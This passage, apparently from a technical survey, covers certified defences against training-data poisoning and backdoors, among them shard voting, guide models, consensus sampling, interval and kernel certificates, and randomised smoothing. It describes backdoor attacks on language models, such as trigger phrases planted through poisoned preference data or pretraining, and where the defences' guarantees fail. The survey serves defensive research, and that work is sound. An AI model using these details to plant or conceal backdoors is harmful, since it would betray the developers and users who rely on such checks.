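| Average number of stable tokens, with run-off | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Harmful first token blocked | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |
| Average number of tokens for which harmful text is blocked | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

The harmful text in the last two rows was the less safe answer in each pair. Even with a single poisoned example, the run-off guarantees only about eight tokens, perhaps half a sentence. The models chose their tokens partly at random, so the proof holds only if the developer fixes the random seeds.

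The multi-turn method gives much higher figures for validity, but they are hard to believe. For Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, it certifies the first token on 95.5% of prompts against nine changes, compared with 26.2% when it certifies each prompt individually. Yet 34% of the prompts could not be certified individually against even seven changes. Each model votes on every prompt, so an attacker who corrupts nine of the 20 models can cast nine votes for a harmful token on all of them. Under the proof's worst-case assumptions, those nine votes should overturn the result on most of the prompts where seven well-chosen changes could do so. The optimisation problem as printed also computes the largest share of prompts that the attacker can change, while the theorem uses the result as the share that stays safe. A defender should check the code before relying on these results.

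Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real backdoor attack, poisoning about 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject after the words "What do you think?". In the worst case for a single model, the attack raised mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points. Voting cut the rise to 5.7 points and reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons.

No certificate covers this attack, which poisoned far more than nine examples and almost certainly reached every shard. Some of the improvement may be because each shard model trained for only 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000. There was no comparison with a single model trained for 250 steps.

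### What the vote takes for granted

The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, and all 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model. A pretraining backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted could have made them all vote for a harmful call, which would then have received the largest possible radius. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested uncertified defences and found that those built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

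The certificate also protects wrong answers, and the tool-calling system picked the wrong tool a third of the time.

### Extending the vote to pretraining

A developer could cover pretraining by pretraining a separate model on each shard. Withstanding the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor takes at least 501 shards. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained shows what this would involve, if the developer keeps to their ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter:

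| | One model | 501 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training text per model | 260 billion tokens | 519 million tokens |
| Parameters per model | 13 billion | 26 million |
| Parameters in total | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Total training computation | 1 | about 1/500 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Both are 501 times smaller for each shard model, so training one takes about 1/251,000 of the original computation, and training all of them takes about 1/501. Answering takes about as much computation as before, since the total number of parameters is the same. But a vote among models with 26 million parameters can't do most of what people want from a model with 13 billion.

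The developer could use the saved computation to train more effectively on each shard, but the gain would be limited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that, with 200 million tokens of text and no limit on computation, the best recipe performs as well as a standard recipe given 5.17 times as much data. If the same factor applied here, a shard would be equivalent to about 2.7 billion tokens, or 1% of the original text.

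The vote can work with 501 shards only if all the models agree. If the winning token leads by 40 percentage points, the vote needs about 1,250 shards, each with 208 million tokens.

### Using other models as a check

A small model trained on trusted data can still be useful as a guard for a large one. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) train a small guide model from scratch on text from one field, such as medicine. The large model $L$ proposes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The system accepts it only if

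$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \, G(y)$$

where $G(y)$ is the probability that the guide would write $y$ without seeing the prompt, $N$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $k$ sets the strictness. After $T$ rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. It can therefore produce a particular answer $y$ with probability at most $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$, whatever the prompt. The proof assumes nothing about $L$, so it holds even if someone poisoned the large model's pretraining.

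Emde and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model and a 184-million-parameter guide. The unguarded model scored 73.4% on a set of medical questions. When they capped the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set at $10^{-5}$, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a cap of $10^{-10}$ it fell to 47.7%. The guide is small, so running it adds little to the response time.

The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, and an attacker may accept any of a huge number of them. The guide also can't reliably tell a medical statement from its opposite, so dangerous advice on the right topic may get through. In the medical test, Emde and colleagues trained the guide partly on the large model's own answers. A defender who distrusts the large model should leave that step out, because poison in the large model could reach the guide through those answers.

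Another approach compares several complete models from different developers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least $s$ of the models are safe, but not which ones. The system draws an answer from a random model and computes how likely each model was to give it. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these likelihoods divided by the average of all of them. It almost always rejects an answer that only a backdoored model would give. After $R$ rejections, the system abstains.

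The chance of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models. If those models give a harmful answer to a prompt once in a million times and $R$ is 10, the bound is one in 100,000. The bound also covers backdoors from pretraining, unless the attacker has planted the same backdoor in more models than the method allows.

Even honest language models may rarely give the same answers with similar probabilities, which would make the system abstain often. If $Z$ measures this overlap, the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, which is 35% for $Z = 0.1$ and $R = 10$. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention by returning one of the rejected answers. In the same example, the system would give an answer in that 35% of cases, but the bound would give no useful guarantee that the answer is safe.

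Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, found that too little overlap between models' answers is a serious problem in practice. They trained two models to end every answer with a joke, and trained each to begin its answers with a different word. Consensus sampling over whole answers abstained on every request, because no full answer was likely under both models. Their method instead checks for agreement at every token and uses the agreed text to train a single new model. That model ended 94% of its answers with the joke and never used either opening word. It answers as fast as an ordinary model, but it has no certificate.

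In principle, a developer could combine this kind of training with a certificate. If an ensemble writes the answers to trusted prompts for a new model's training set, and every answer has a certified radius of at least 5, then five poisoned examples can't change that training set. They therefore can't change the new model either, provided that its training is deterministic. Narang and colleagues don't attempt this. The stable passages in Ghitu and Wicker's results are short, which suggests that it would work only for very short answers, such as the choice of a tool.

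Some other recent certificates protect less than their descriptions might suggest. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses backdoors from pretraining, but only in text classifiers and only when the trigger alters a limited share of the input. *SMSR* (2026) uses a vote to protect the memory that an agent reads while it runs, but not the agent's training data.

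### Limiting the effect of flipped preferences

Instead of running many models, a developer can train one and prove a limit on how far poison moves its parameters. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove such a limit in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* for an attacker who reverses at most $K$ preferences. They study log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, reversing a preference changes its gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters. The developer can therefore work out before training which $K$ preferences could do the most harm, drop them, and train on the rest.

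The proof doesn't cover neural networks whose features change during training, and the guarantee may be vacuous even for the models it does cover. The limit on how far the parameters can shift is a bound on the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss, so it becomes large when the curvature is tiny, as it can be. With 100,000 pairs, 250 reversals, 1,000 features and the method's main hyperparameter at a common value of 0.1, the general formula gives a limit of at least 150. Since an answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, a shift of that size could reverse almost any preference. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that increases the curvature, but it also pulls the model away from what it would have learned from clean data.

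## Bounding the training run itself

Filtering and voting both change how a developer trains a model. Another family of methods keeps ordinary training, or something close to it, and calculates how much an attacker could have changed the resulting model. The developer gets a single model trained on all the data, and it answers as quickly as an undefended one.

The most general of these methods is Abstract Gradient Training. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) and later extended it. The method runs alongside training and tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every parameter. These intervals form a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced.

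### How the box moves

Training starts from fixed parameters that the attacker can't influence, so at first the lowest and highest values are equal. At each step the program does four things:

1. It runs the batch through the network with intervals in place of numbers. This gives the lowest and highest output that any parameters in the current box could produce.
2. It works backwards through the network in the same way and finds the lowest and highest possible gradient for each example.
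3. It combines these into a lowest average gradient $G_L$ and a highest average gradient $G_U$, assuming that up to $n$ examples in the batch are poisoned.
4. It moves both ends of the interval for each parameter:

$$\theta_L^{\text{new}} = \theta_L - \alpha\, G_U, \qquad \theta_U^{\text{new}} = \theta_U - \alpha\, G_L$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the lower end moves by the highest gradient. To certify a prediction after training, the program computes the range of scores each class could get from any model in the final box. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

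The third step depends on the threat model. If the attacker can only delete examples, the program leaves out the $n$ examples whose absence would shift the average most. If the attacker can make small changes, it widens the gradient intervals of the $n$ examples where widening has the most effect. If the attacker can replace examples with arbitrary ones, the program must clip the gradients. Sosnin and colleagues clip each entry of the gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, which suits intervals better than shrinking the whole gradient. The developer must then train the real model with the same clipping.

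### One update by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts $y$ as $\theta x$. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for one example is $x(\theta x - y)$. Earlier steps have left $\theta$ somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $\kappa$ is 5. The attacker can replace one of the four examples in the batch.

| Example | $x$ | $y$ | Gradient at $\theta = 0.9$ | Gradient at $\theta = 1.1$ |
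|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

For the lowest average, the program keeps the three smallest values in the column for 0.9 and adds a planted gradient of −5:

$$G_L = \frac{-4.4 - 2.1 - 1.1 - 5}{4} = -3.15$$

For the highest, it keeps the three largest values in the column for 1.1 and adds a planted gradient of 5:

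$$G_U = \frac{0.4 - 0.9 - 1.9 + 5}{4} = 0.65$$

The new interval runs from $0.9 - 0.065 = 0.835$ to $1.1 + 0.315 = 1.415$, so its width has grown from 0.2 to 0.58. If every starting value between 0.9 and 1.1 is possible, the attacker can reach only values from 0.865 to 1.385. The interval is a little too wide because its lower end combines a parameter of 0.9 with gradients for a parameter of 1.1.

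### Why the boxes keep growing

This small error accumulates, even in steps where the attacker does nothing. Suppose the next batch contains the same four examples, none of them poisoned, and $\theta$ is again between 0.9 and 1.1. A real training step would move $\theta$ from 0.9 to 1.1, or from 1.1 to 1.25. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15 because the examples pull both values towards the same best fit. But the box now runs from 1.05 to 1.3, so it has widened to 0.25. After eight such steps, the real gap would be about 0.02 and the box would be about 1.2 wide.

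Several other simplifications make the box looser. The program picks the worst $n$ examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. It also allows $n$ poisoned examples in every batch, so certifying a model against $n$ poisoned examples in the whole dataset means bounding the effect of a much larger attack. Interval bounds tend to loosen exponentially as a network gets deeper, and are particularly loose for the usual loss function in tasks with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than developers would normally choose.

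In the 2025 version of their work, Sosnin and colleagues measured the looseness on a task small enough to check by brute force. The task had 128 training points, a 10-parameter model and 14 training steps, and the attacker could flip one label. They compared the interval method with optimisation programs, which express the training steps as constraints so that a solver can look for the lowest and highest value of each parameter.

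| Method | Total width of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear program, whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program, five steps at a time | 52.2 | about 15 hours |
| Mixed-integer program, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record choices such as which label the attacker flips. The last row is exact because each end of every interval was reached by a single flip, so the interval box was 22 times too wide. Solving the run in pieces loses precision because each piece passes only a box to the next. Solving it in pieces of several steps also took longer than solving the whole run at once, perhaps because the wide boxes made the later pieces harder to solve.

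MIBP-CERT, a method by Tobias Lorenz and colleagues, also works one step at a time with a mixed-integer program. According to Sosnin and colleagues, it covers only attacks that make small changes to the training examples, though the attacker may change every example. It is sound but incomplete, like the interval method.

### What the interval method costs and certifies

Sosnin and colleagues estimate that, in the simplest case, their method takes four times as much computation as normal training and inference, because interval arithmetic takes at most four times as much as ordinary arithmetic. In their experiments, it typically took less than twice as long as normal. They also adapted CROWN, an existing method for bounding a network's outputs, to parameters that are intervals. CROWN takes more computation than plain intervals and usually gives tighter boxes for deep networks, but plain intervals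 can be tighter for shallow ones. The researchers computed both and kept the tighter bound for each parameter.

A vote over shards still gives stronger guarantees. On MNIST with flipped labels, the vote certified more than the interval method at every budget, but the researchers estimated that a vote among 3,000 models would take about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. To get useful bounds for ten classes, they first had to compress each image to 32 numbers, which is safe only because the attacker could not change the images.

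The interval method works best when the attacker can't influence most of the network. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a classifier to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest disease. They then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease and possibly poisoned. If the attacker could only change labels, certified accuracy stayed above the pretrained model's ordinary accuracy up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, or a fifth of the disease scans. Beyond that, the certificate can't rule out that training on the untrusted scans made the classifier less accurate.

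They also tested a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They pretrained it on five videos, then trained its later layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, where some steering labels might be wrong. The certified error rose with the number of wrong labels and depended strongly on how wrong each could be. In the case they illustrated, 300 labels were each off by at most 0.01. That attacker is much weaker than Han and colleagues' attacker, who redrew the lane boundary in the wrong direction.

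The per-batch budget could help the car maker with 25 annotation firms. The car maker knows which firm supplied each photo, so it can build every batch of 2,000 from 80 photos per firm. A certificate for 80 replacements per batch then covers all 2,000 photos that any one firm supplied. If the batches are random, one might by chance contain more than 80 photos from the same firm. Sosnin and colleagues note that if the attacker doesn't know the order of the data, statistics can put an upper bound on the probability of this, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated probability.

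### Putting the attack, training and test into one program

The exact box in the table still contains some combinations of parameter values that no attack produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this last source of looseness by encoding both training and the test predictions in one mixed-integer program. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker altered it. Other variables hold the altered data, the parameters after each step and the trained model's prediction on each test input. Constraints link these variables by the formulas of ordinary training, and the solver searches for the attack that causes the most errors.

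The solver bounds the worst-case attack from below and above. Each solution it finds is a working attack, so the true worst case is at least that bad. It also maintains a limit that no attack can exceed, which serves as the certificate. If the two bounds meet, the certificate is exact and the method is both sound and complete. If the solver stops earlier, the certificate is still sound but may be loose.

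They meet only on very small problems. The researchers used three datasets, with 80, 100 and 320 training examples, and models with a single linear layer. They gave the solver one hour per problem. On the dataset with 100 examples, the solver proved the worst case for up to five flipped labels but not for six. Interval methods and MIBP-CERT certified an accuracy of 0% in every experiment. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the datasets, which were smaller than those in earlier work on these methods. In a small batch, one poisoned example makes up a large share of the average gradient.

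For flipped labels, the program goes only slightly further than brute force. There are about 3.9 million ways to flip four of 100 labels, and the researchers' search procedure, which retrains many copies of the model at once, can try them all. Flipping five labels gives about 75 million. The program is more useful when the attacker chooses from a continuous range, because the possible attacks can't be tried one by one. On the 320-example dataset, where the model predicts how a patient's diabetes will progress, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The solver found the provably worst attack on training, which made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

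A developer could not certify a lane detector this way, but a researcher can use it on a toy problem to see how much precision a faster method loses, and where.

### One seed and one order of the data

Abstract Gradient Training and the exact program both produce certificates for one particular training run. They assume the fixed starting parameters and data order mentioned in the opening section, and that each replacement example takes the original's position in that order. The certificates hold even if the attacker knows all of this in advance. If the developer retrains with a different random seed, the old certificate no longer applies.

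Many training programs shuffle a list of examples, and adding one example can change the positions of all the others. The developer should therefore fix each example's position by a rule that doesn't depend on the other examples, much as a vote over shards needs a hash to assign each example to a shard. Sosnin and colleagues say that Abstract Gradient Training could do without these assumptions, but with more computation and looser bounds.

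### Treating a very wide network as a kernel method

Much of the difficulty so far comes from following thousands of training steps, which can be avoided for extremely wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, the trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method, which compares a new input with every training example and adds up the training labels, weighted by similarity. The neural tangent kernel is the similarity measure that corresponds to a given network design.

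LabelCert, a method from 2025, used this equivalence to give exact certificates against flipped labels. But its kernel method, a support vector machine, gives each training example a weight that can change when the attacker flips a label. LabelCert therefore had to solve a mixed-integer program and was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* avoids the problem with a method called ScaLabelCert. A support vector machine has a setting $C$, which is the largest weight that any example can have. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the similarity between training examples $i$ and $j$. If

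$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1$$

then raising any weight never makes the training objective worse, whatever the labels are. Every weight therefore goes up to $C$ and stays there, and flipping labels can't change it. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for a new input $t$ is simply the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\, Q_{ti}$$

A small $C$ prevents the model from giving difficult examples extra weight, which can lower accuracy. In the paper's tests, accuracy remained competitive.

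### Counting the flips an attacker needs

With fixed weights, finding the best attack is easy. Suppose a lane model trained on seven photos has to choose between "left bend" and "right bend". For one new frame, the photos contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the score for "left bend". The total is 12, so the model predicts "left bend".

Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first photo's label lowers the total by 10, to 2. Flipping the second lowers it by another 8, to −6, and the prediction changes. The first photo has the largest contribution, so no other single flip could change the prediction either. The attacker therefore needs two flips, and the certified radius is 1.

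The same argument works for any number of examples. To change the prediction, the attacker has to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than half the total. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first takes the fewest flips, so the program sorts the contributions and counts how many are needed to pass half. For $n$ examples this takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and the answer is exact. With more than two classes, the program counts how many flips each rival class needs to overtake the winner and takes the smallest number.

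Kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained on squared error, allows the same calculation. Its weights never depend on the labels, so the calculation needs no condition on $C$. However, it requires the similarity of every pair of training examples, which is 2.5 billion numbers for 50,000 photos.

On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine trained on all the data still had some certified predictions at up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. A plain vote among 1,000 models can't certify a prediction against more than 500 flips. In the paper's comparison with Abstract Gradient Training on the same image features, ScaLabelCert certified much more, although the models were similar rather than identical.

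### Exact certificates inside a vote

With a plain vote, the developer has to assume that one flipped label is enough to change a base model's vote. If the developer can prove that each base model withstands more flips, they can also prove that overturning the whole vote takes more. EnsembleCert, from the same paper, does this calculation.

Suppose ten base models vote 7 to 3 for "left bend", which also wins ties. The attacker has to change three votes, so the plain certificate covers two flipped labels. If changing a base model's vote takes at least 80 flips within its shard, the attacker needs at least 240 flips, and the certificate covers 239. In real cases, the number of flips needed differs by base model and by class. EnsembleCert finds the combination of vote changes that needs the fewest flips. It does this in polynomial time by treating the task as a knapsack problem, in which each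 base model is an item with several options, each requiring a certain number of flips.

A few large shards did better than many small ones when the base model was kernel regression. The table gives the median number of flipped labels that the certificate covers, taken over the test images that the model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Few shards | Many shards |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips with 10 shards | 173 flips with 1,000 shards |
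| MNIST | 356 flips with 12 shards | 82 flips with 1,200 shards |

These results depend on strong regularisation, a penalty that stops the model from relying heavily on a few examples. With weak regularisation, a few flips can change a base model even when its shard is large, so the plain vote's assumption is nearly right. On CIFAR-10, the median under weak regularisation rose almost in proportion to the number of shards. The trend reversed at a penalty setting between 1 and 5, though the turning point depends on the dataset. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table use a setting of 100, and the MNIST figures use 0.1.

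The comparison also covers only ensembles of the same kind of base model. Levine and Feizi's plain vote on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 shards and other base models, and it certified half of all test images against 392 flipped labels, well above 219. EnsembleCert shows that a developer may not need hundreds of shards, but it has not beaten the best plain vote on this dataset.

Not splitting the data at all may even be better. In the paper's experiments, a single model trained on everything had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same model. In telling handwritten ones from sevens, the best ensemble's certified accuracy fell to zero at a budget where the single model still had almost 80%.

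Computing EnsembleCert's certificates on CIFAR-10 took from 5 seconds per image with 50 shards to almost 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST it took up to about 4 minutes per image. A lane detector that has 33 milliseconds to process each frame could therefore use such certificates only in testing before release.

EnsembleCert can also use certificates from other methods. The researchers tried it with Abstract Gradient Training, which doesn't require infinitely wide networks, on small numbers of shards. Certified accuracy was substantially higher than with the plain vote. They tested this only on CIFAR-10 because they had to repeat the interval calculation for each budget.

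### From infinite width to a real network

The kernel certificates assume that the attacker can change labels but not inputs. The image features came from networks trained on all the images, as in Levine and Feizi's vote against flipped labels, and the similarities also depend on the images.

The other assumption is infinite width. If $w$ is the width of a real network's narrowest layer, its output differs from the kernel method's by at most an amount proportional to

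$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Going from a width of 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces this expression only from 0.22 to 0.014, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. For a real network, the certificate is therefore an approximation, and it is least reliable when the attacker's best attack leaves the two top classes almost tied.

A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the kernel method itself, for which the certificate is exact at any size. The system then has to compare each new input with the training examples, and it loses anything a real network learns that its kernel version doesn't.

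### What each method gives up

| | Abstract Gradient Training | Exact mixed-integer program | ScaLabelCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Small changes, deletions and replacements | Small changes and replacements | Flipped labels only |
| Models | Ordinary networks | One linear layer in the experiments | Infinitely wide networks and kernel methods |
| Quality of the certificate | Sound but often very loose | Exact if the solver finishes | Exact for a single model |
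| Largest demonstrated scale | Later layers of a steering network | 320 training examples | 50,000 training images |
| Fixed seed and data order | Required | Required | Not needed in the infinite-width limit |

The best method depends on what the attacker can change. If the car maker took all 50,000 photos itself and only paid the 25 firms to label them, ScaLabelCert would fit. But one dishonest firm could still flip 2,000 labels, twice the largest number at which the single model on CIFAR-10 had any certified predictions. If the firms also supply the photos, only Abstract Gradient Training applies at this scale, and the car maker would have to run it to find out whether the certificates are vacuous. Sorting whole firms into three shards defends against the same attacker with three ordinary training runs.

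## Randomised training and triggers at test time

Abstract Gradient Training certifies one training run with one fixed random seed. Another family of defences adds random noise to training. With enough noise, a few poisoned examples can only slightly shift the probabilities of the models that training might produce. The system answers with the prediction that most of those models would make, and a slight shift can't change that prediction if it has a clear majority. The attacker may know the data, the algorithm and the amount of noise, but not the random numbers.

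### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy, and smaller values mean stronger privacy; in the section on filtering, it was the share of poisoned data. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the model by limiting how much any single record can influence it. The same limit applies to poisoned records, and *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses it to bound the effect of poisoning.

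Take $\delta = 0$ first. An attacker who changes $k$ records could do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The total factor is therefore at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose a lane model chooses between "left bend" and "right bend", and 95% of the models that training might produce answer "left bend" for a certain frame. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probability of "right bend" can grow as follows:

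| Changed records | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible probability of "right bend" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

After four changes, "left bend" still has a majority, because $0.05 \cdot e^{2}$ is about 0.37. After five changes it might not, so the certified radius is 4.

This certificate covers the majority answer. A developer who trains and deploys only one private model has a weaker guarantee, because four changed records could raise that model's chance of misclassifying the frame from 5% to 37%.

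DP-SGD is the usual private training method for neural networks. At every step, it clips each example's gradient to limit how far one record can move the sum, then adds Gaussian noise to hide a movement of that size. Its $\delta$ is above zero, which weakens the certificate because each changed record adds $\delta$ to the bound as well as multiplying it by $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the added terms alone total 0.19 after two changes and 0.56 after three. Even a prediction on which all the models agree therefore has a radius of at most 2.

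Real attacks do much less damage than the bound allows. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, trained CIFAR-10 models with these privacy settings while an attacker tampered with up to 500 images. One strong attack succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 65% with no defence. Private training lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%, and they note that it can take about ten times as long. Ma and colleagues saw a similar gap between their attacks and their theory.

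### The price of estimating a probability

With neural networks, as with bagging, the developer has to estimate these probabilities by training many models and counting their answers. If 950 of 1,000 models answer "left bend", the true probability might be as low as about 0.92 at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius in the example from 4 to 3.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the developer can rule out only error probabilities above about 0.7%, which gives a radius of 8 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$. Training 10,000 models raises the maximum radius to 13.

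The other way to get a larger radius is to add more noise. A 95% majority needs an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.009 to cover 250 changed records, the number of documents that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. Noise that strong would probably leave most models with little accuracy, and the 95% majority would be lost too.

### Noise on the labels

Randomised smoothing follows the same reasoning without the privacy definition. Researchers first used it against test-time attacks, adding random noise to many copies of an input, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that the proof works for any function with a yes-or-no output, including the whole process of training a classifier and applying it to one input. In that case,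 the noise goes on the training data.

In their defence against flipped labels, the noise reverses each training label with probability $q$. If the winning class then has probability $p$, the prediction is safe against $r$ flipped labels as long as

$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The denominator measures how much one flipped label changes the distribution of noisy label sets. It shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches one half, where the labels become pure noise and the attacker's flips make no difference. With $p = 0.95$, the formula gives a radius of 0 at $q = 0.1$, 2 at $q = 0.3$, 10 at $q = 0.4$ and 41 at $q = 0.45$. In practice $p$ falls as $q$ rises, so the developer has to find the best compromise between them.

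Rosenfeld and colleagues also avoided sampling. They used a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. A standard inequality bounds the effect of randomly flipping labels on that sum, so the developer doesn't have to train any models on noisy labels, and the certificate holds with certainty. The extra work for each prediction grows only linearly with the number of training examples.

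On photos of dogs and fish, the defended classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at an attack budget large enough to reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On handwritten ones and sevens, it was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for the undefended version. Linear classifiers need good features, which here came from networks trained beforehand or without labels.

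The paper suggests that this defence also covers clean-label attacks, on the grounds that changing an image until it no longer fits its label amounts to changing the label. The proof doesn't seem to support this, because it assumes that the features of every training image stay fixed, and altering an image changes its features.

### When the attacker also places a trigger

So far, neither the attacker nor the developer has changed the test input. If the attacker can also add a trigger to it, adding noise to the training data isn't enough, but the developer can add noise to the test input as well.

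RAB, by Weber, Xu and colleagues, uses smoothing to defend against backdoors whose trigger is a small change in pixel values. The change is measured by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and a simple formula gives the radius. *BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), is more elaborate. To build each training set, it draws a random subsample, as in bagging, then changes each pixel to a different random value with a fixed probability, such as 20%. It can also change labels this way. Before each model classifies a test input, BagFlip randomly changes the input's pixels in the same way.

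The certificate has to hold for any learning algorithm, so the proof assumes the worst one that fits the observed votes. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example, in which the noisy datasets and inputs fall into three groups:

| Group | Probability without an attack | Probability under attack | Where the worst algorithm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes rarer | 40% | 10% | Everywhere |
| Unchanged | 50% | 50% | Everywhere |
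| Becomes more common | 10% | 40% | Half of the cases |

This algorithm is right 95% of the time without an attack, which matches the observed votes. As many of its correct answers as possible come from cases that the attack makes rare. Under attack it is right in 10% + 50% + 20% = 80% of cases, which is still a majority, so the prediction is safe. The real calculation has the same form but many more groups.

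The next table compares RAB and BagFlip on two-class tasks, where the trigger and the change to each poisoned image are limited to one pixel. The lower and higher budgets are 1.5% and 3% of the training set for digits, and 0.1% and 0.2% for photos.

| Task and method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, trigger only | Lower budget | Higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten zeros and ones, RAB | 100% | 74.4% | 0% | 0% |
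| Handwritten zeros and ones, BagFlip with 20% noise | 99.6% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 84.6% |
| Two classes of CIFAR-10, RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip with 30% noise | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 29.2% |

These results are for easy tasks and the smallest possible trigger. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and on EMBER, a large malware dataset, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero. On both datasets, accuracy falls if much noise is added. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, also describes smoothing's practical coverage as limited for complex backdoors.

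When there is no trigger, noise can help or do harm, depending on how much the attacker can alter each image. On MNIST, with 1% of the data poisoned and one pixel altered in each poisoned image, BagFlip certified 46% of test images and plain bagging certified none. When the attacker could alter images freely, plain bagging did better than BagFlip at every level of poisoning.

Training 1,000 models on MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and Zhang and colleagues say the rival methods take a similar time. BagFlip then needs a table that converts vote counts into radii, which took two hours to build with an approximation and 85 hours without. An older smoothing method would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the same job. Once the table is built, finding a radius is instant, but all 1,000 models still have to run for each answer. The 99.9% confidence applies to a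 fixed number of predictions, so the developer must eventually train a new set of models.

### Proving each base model safe from the trigger

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) dispenses with noise. It takes the vote over shards described earlier and adds a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no trigger of the permitted size can change a given base model's answer. The verifier that the researchers mostly used computes bounds on a network's output, much like the interval methods in the last section, but over all permitted inputs instead of all reachable parameters. If it can't find a proof for a base model, PECAN assumes that the trigger controls that model's vote. The certified radius is

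$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

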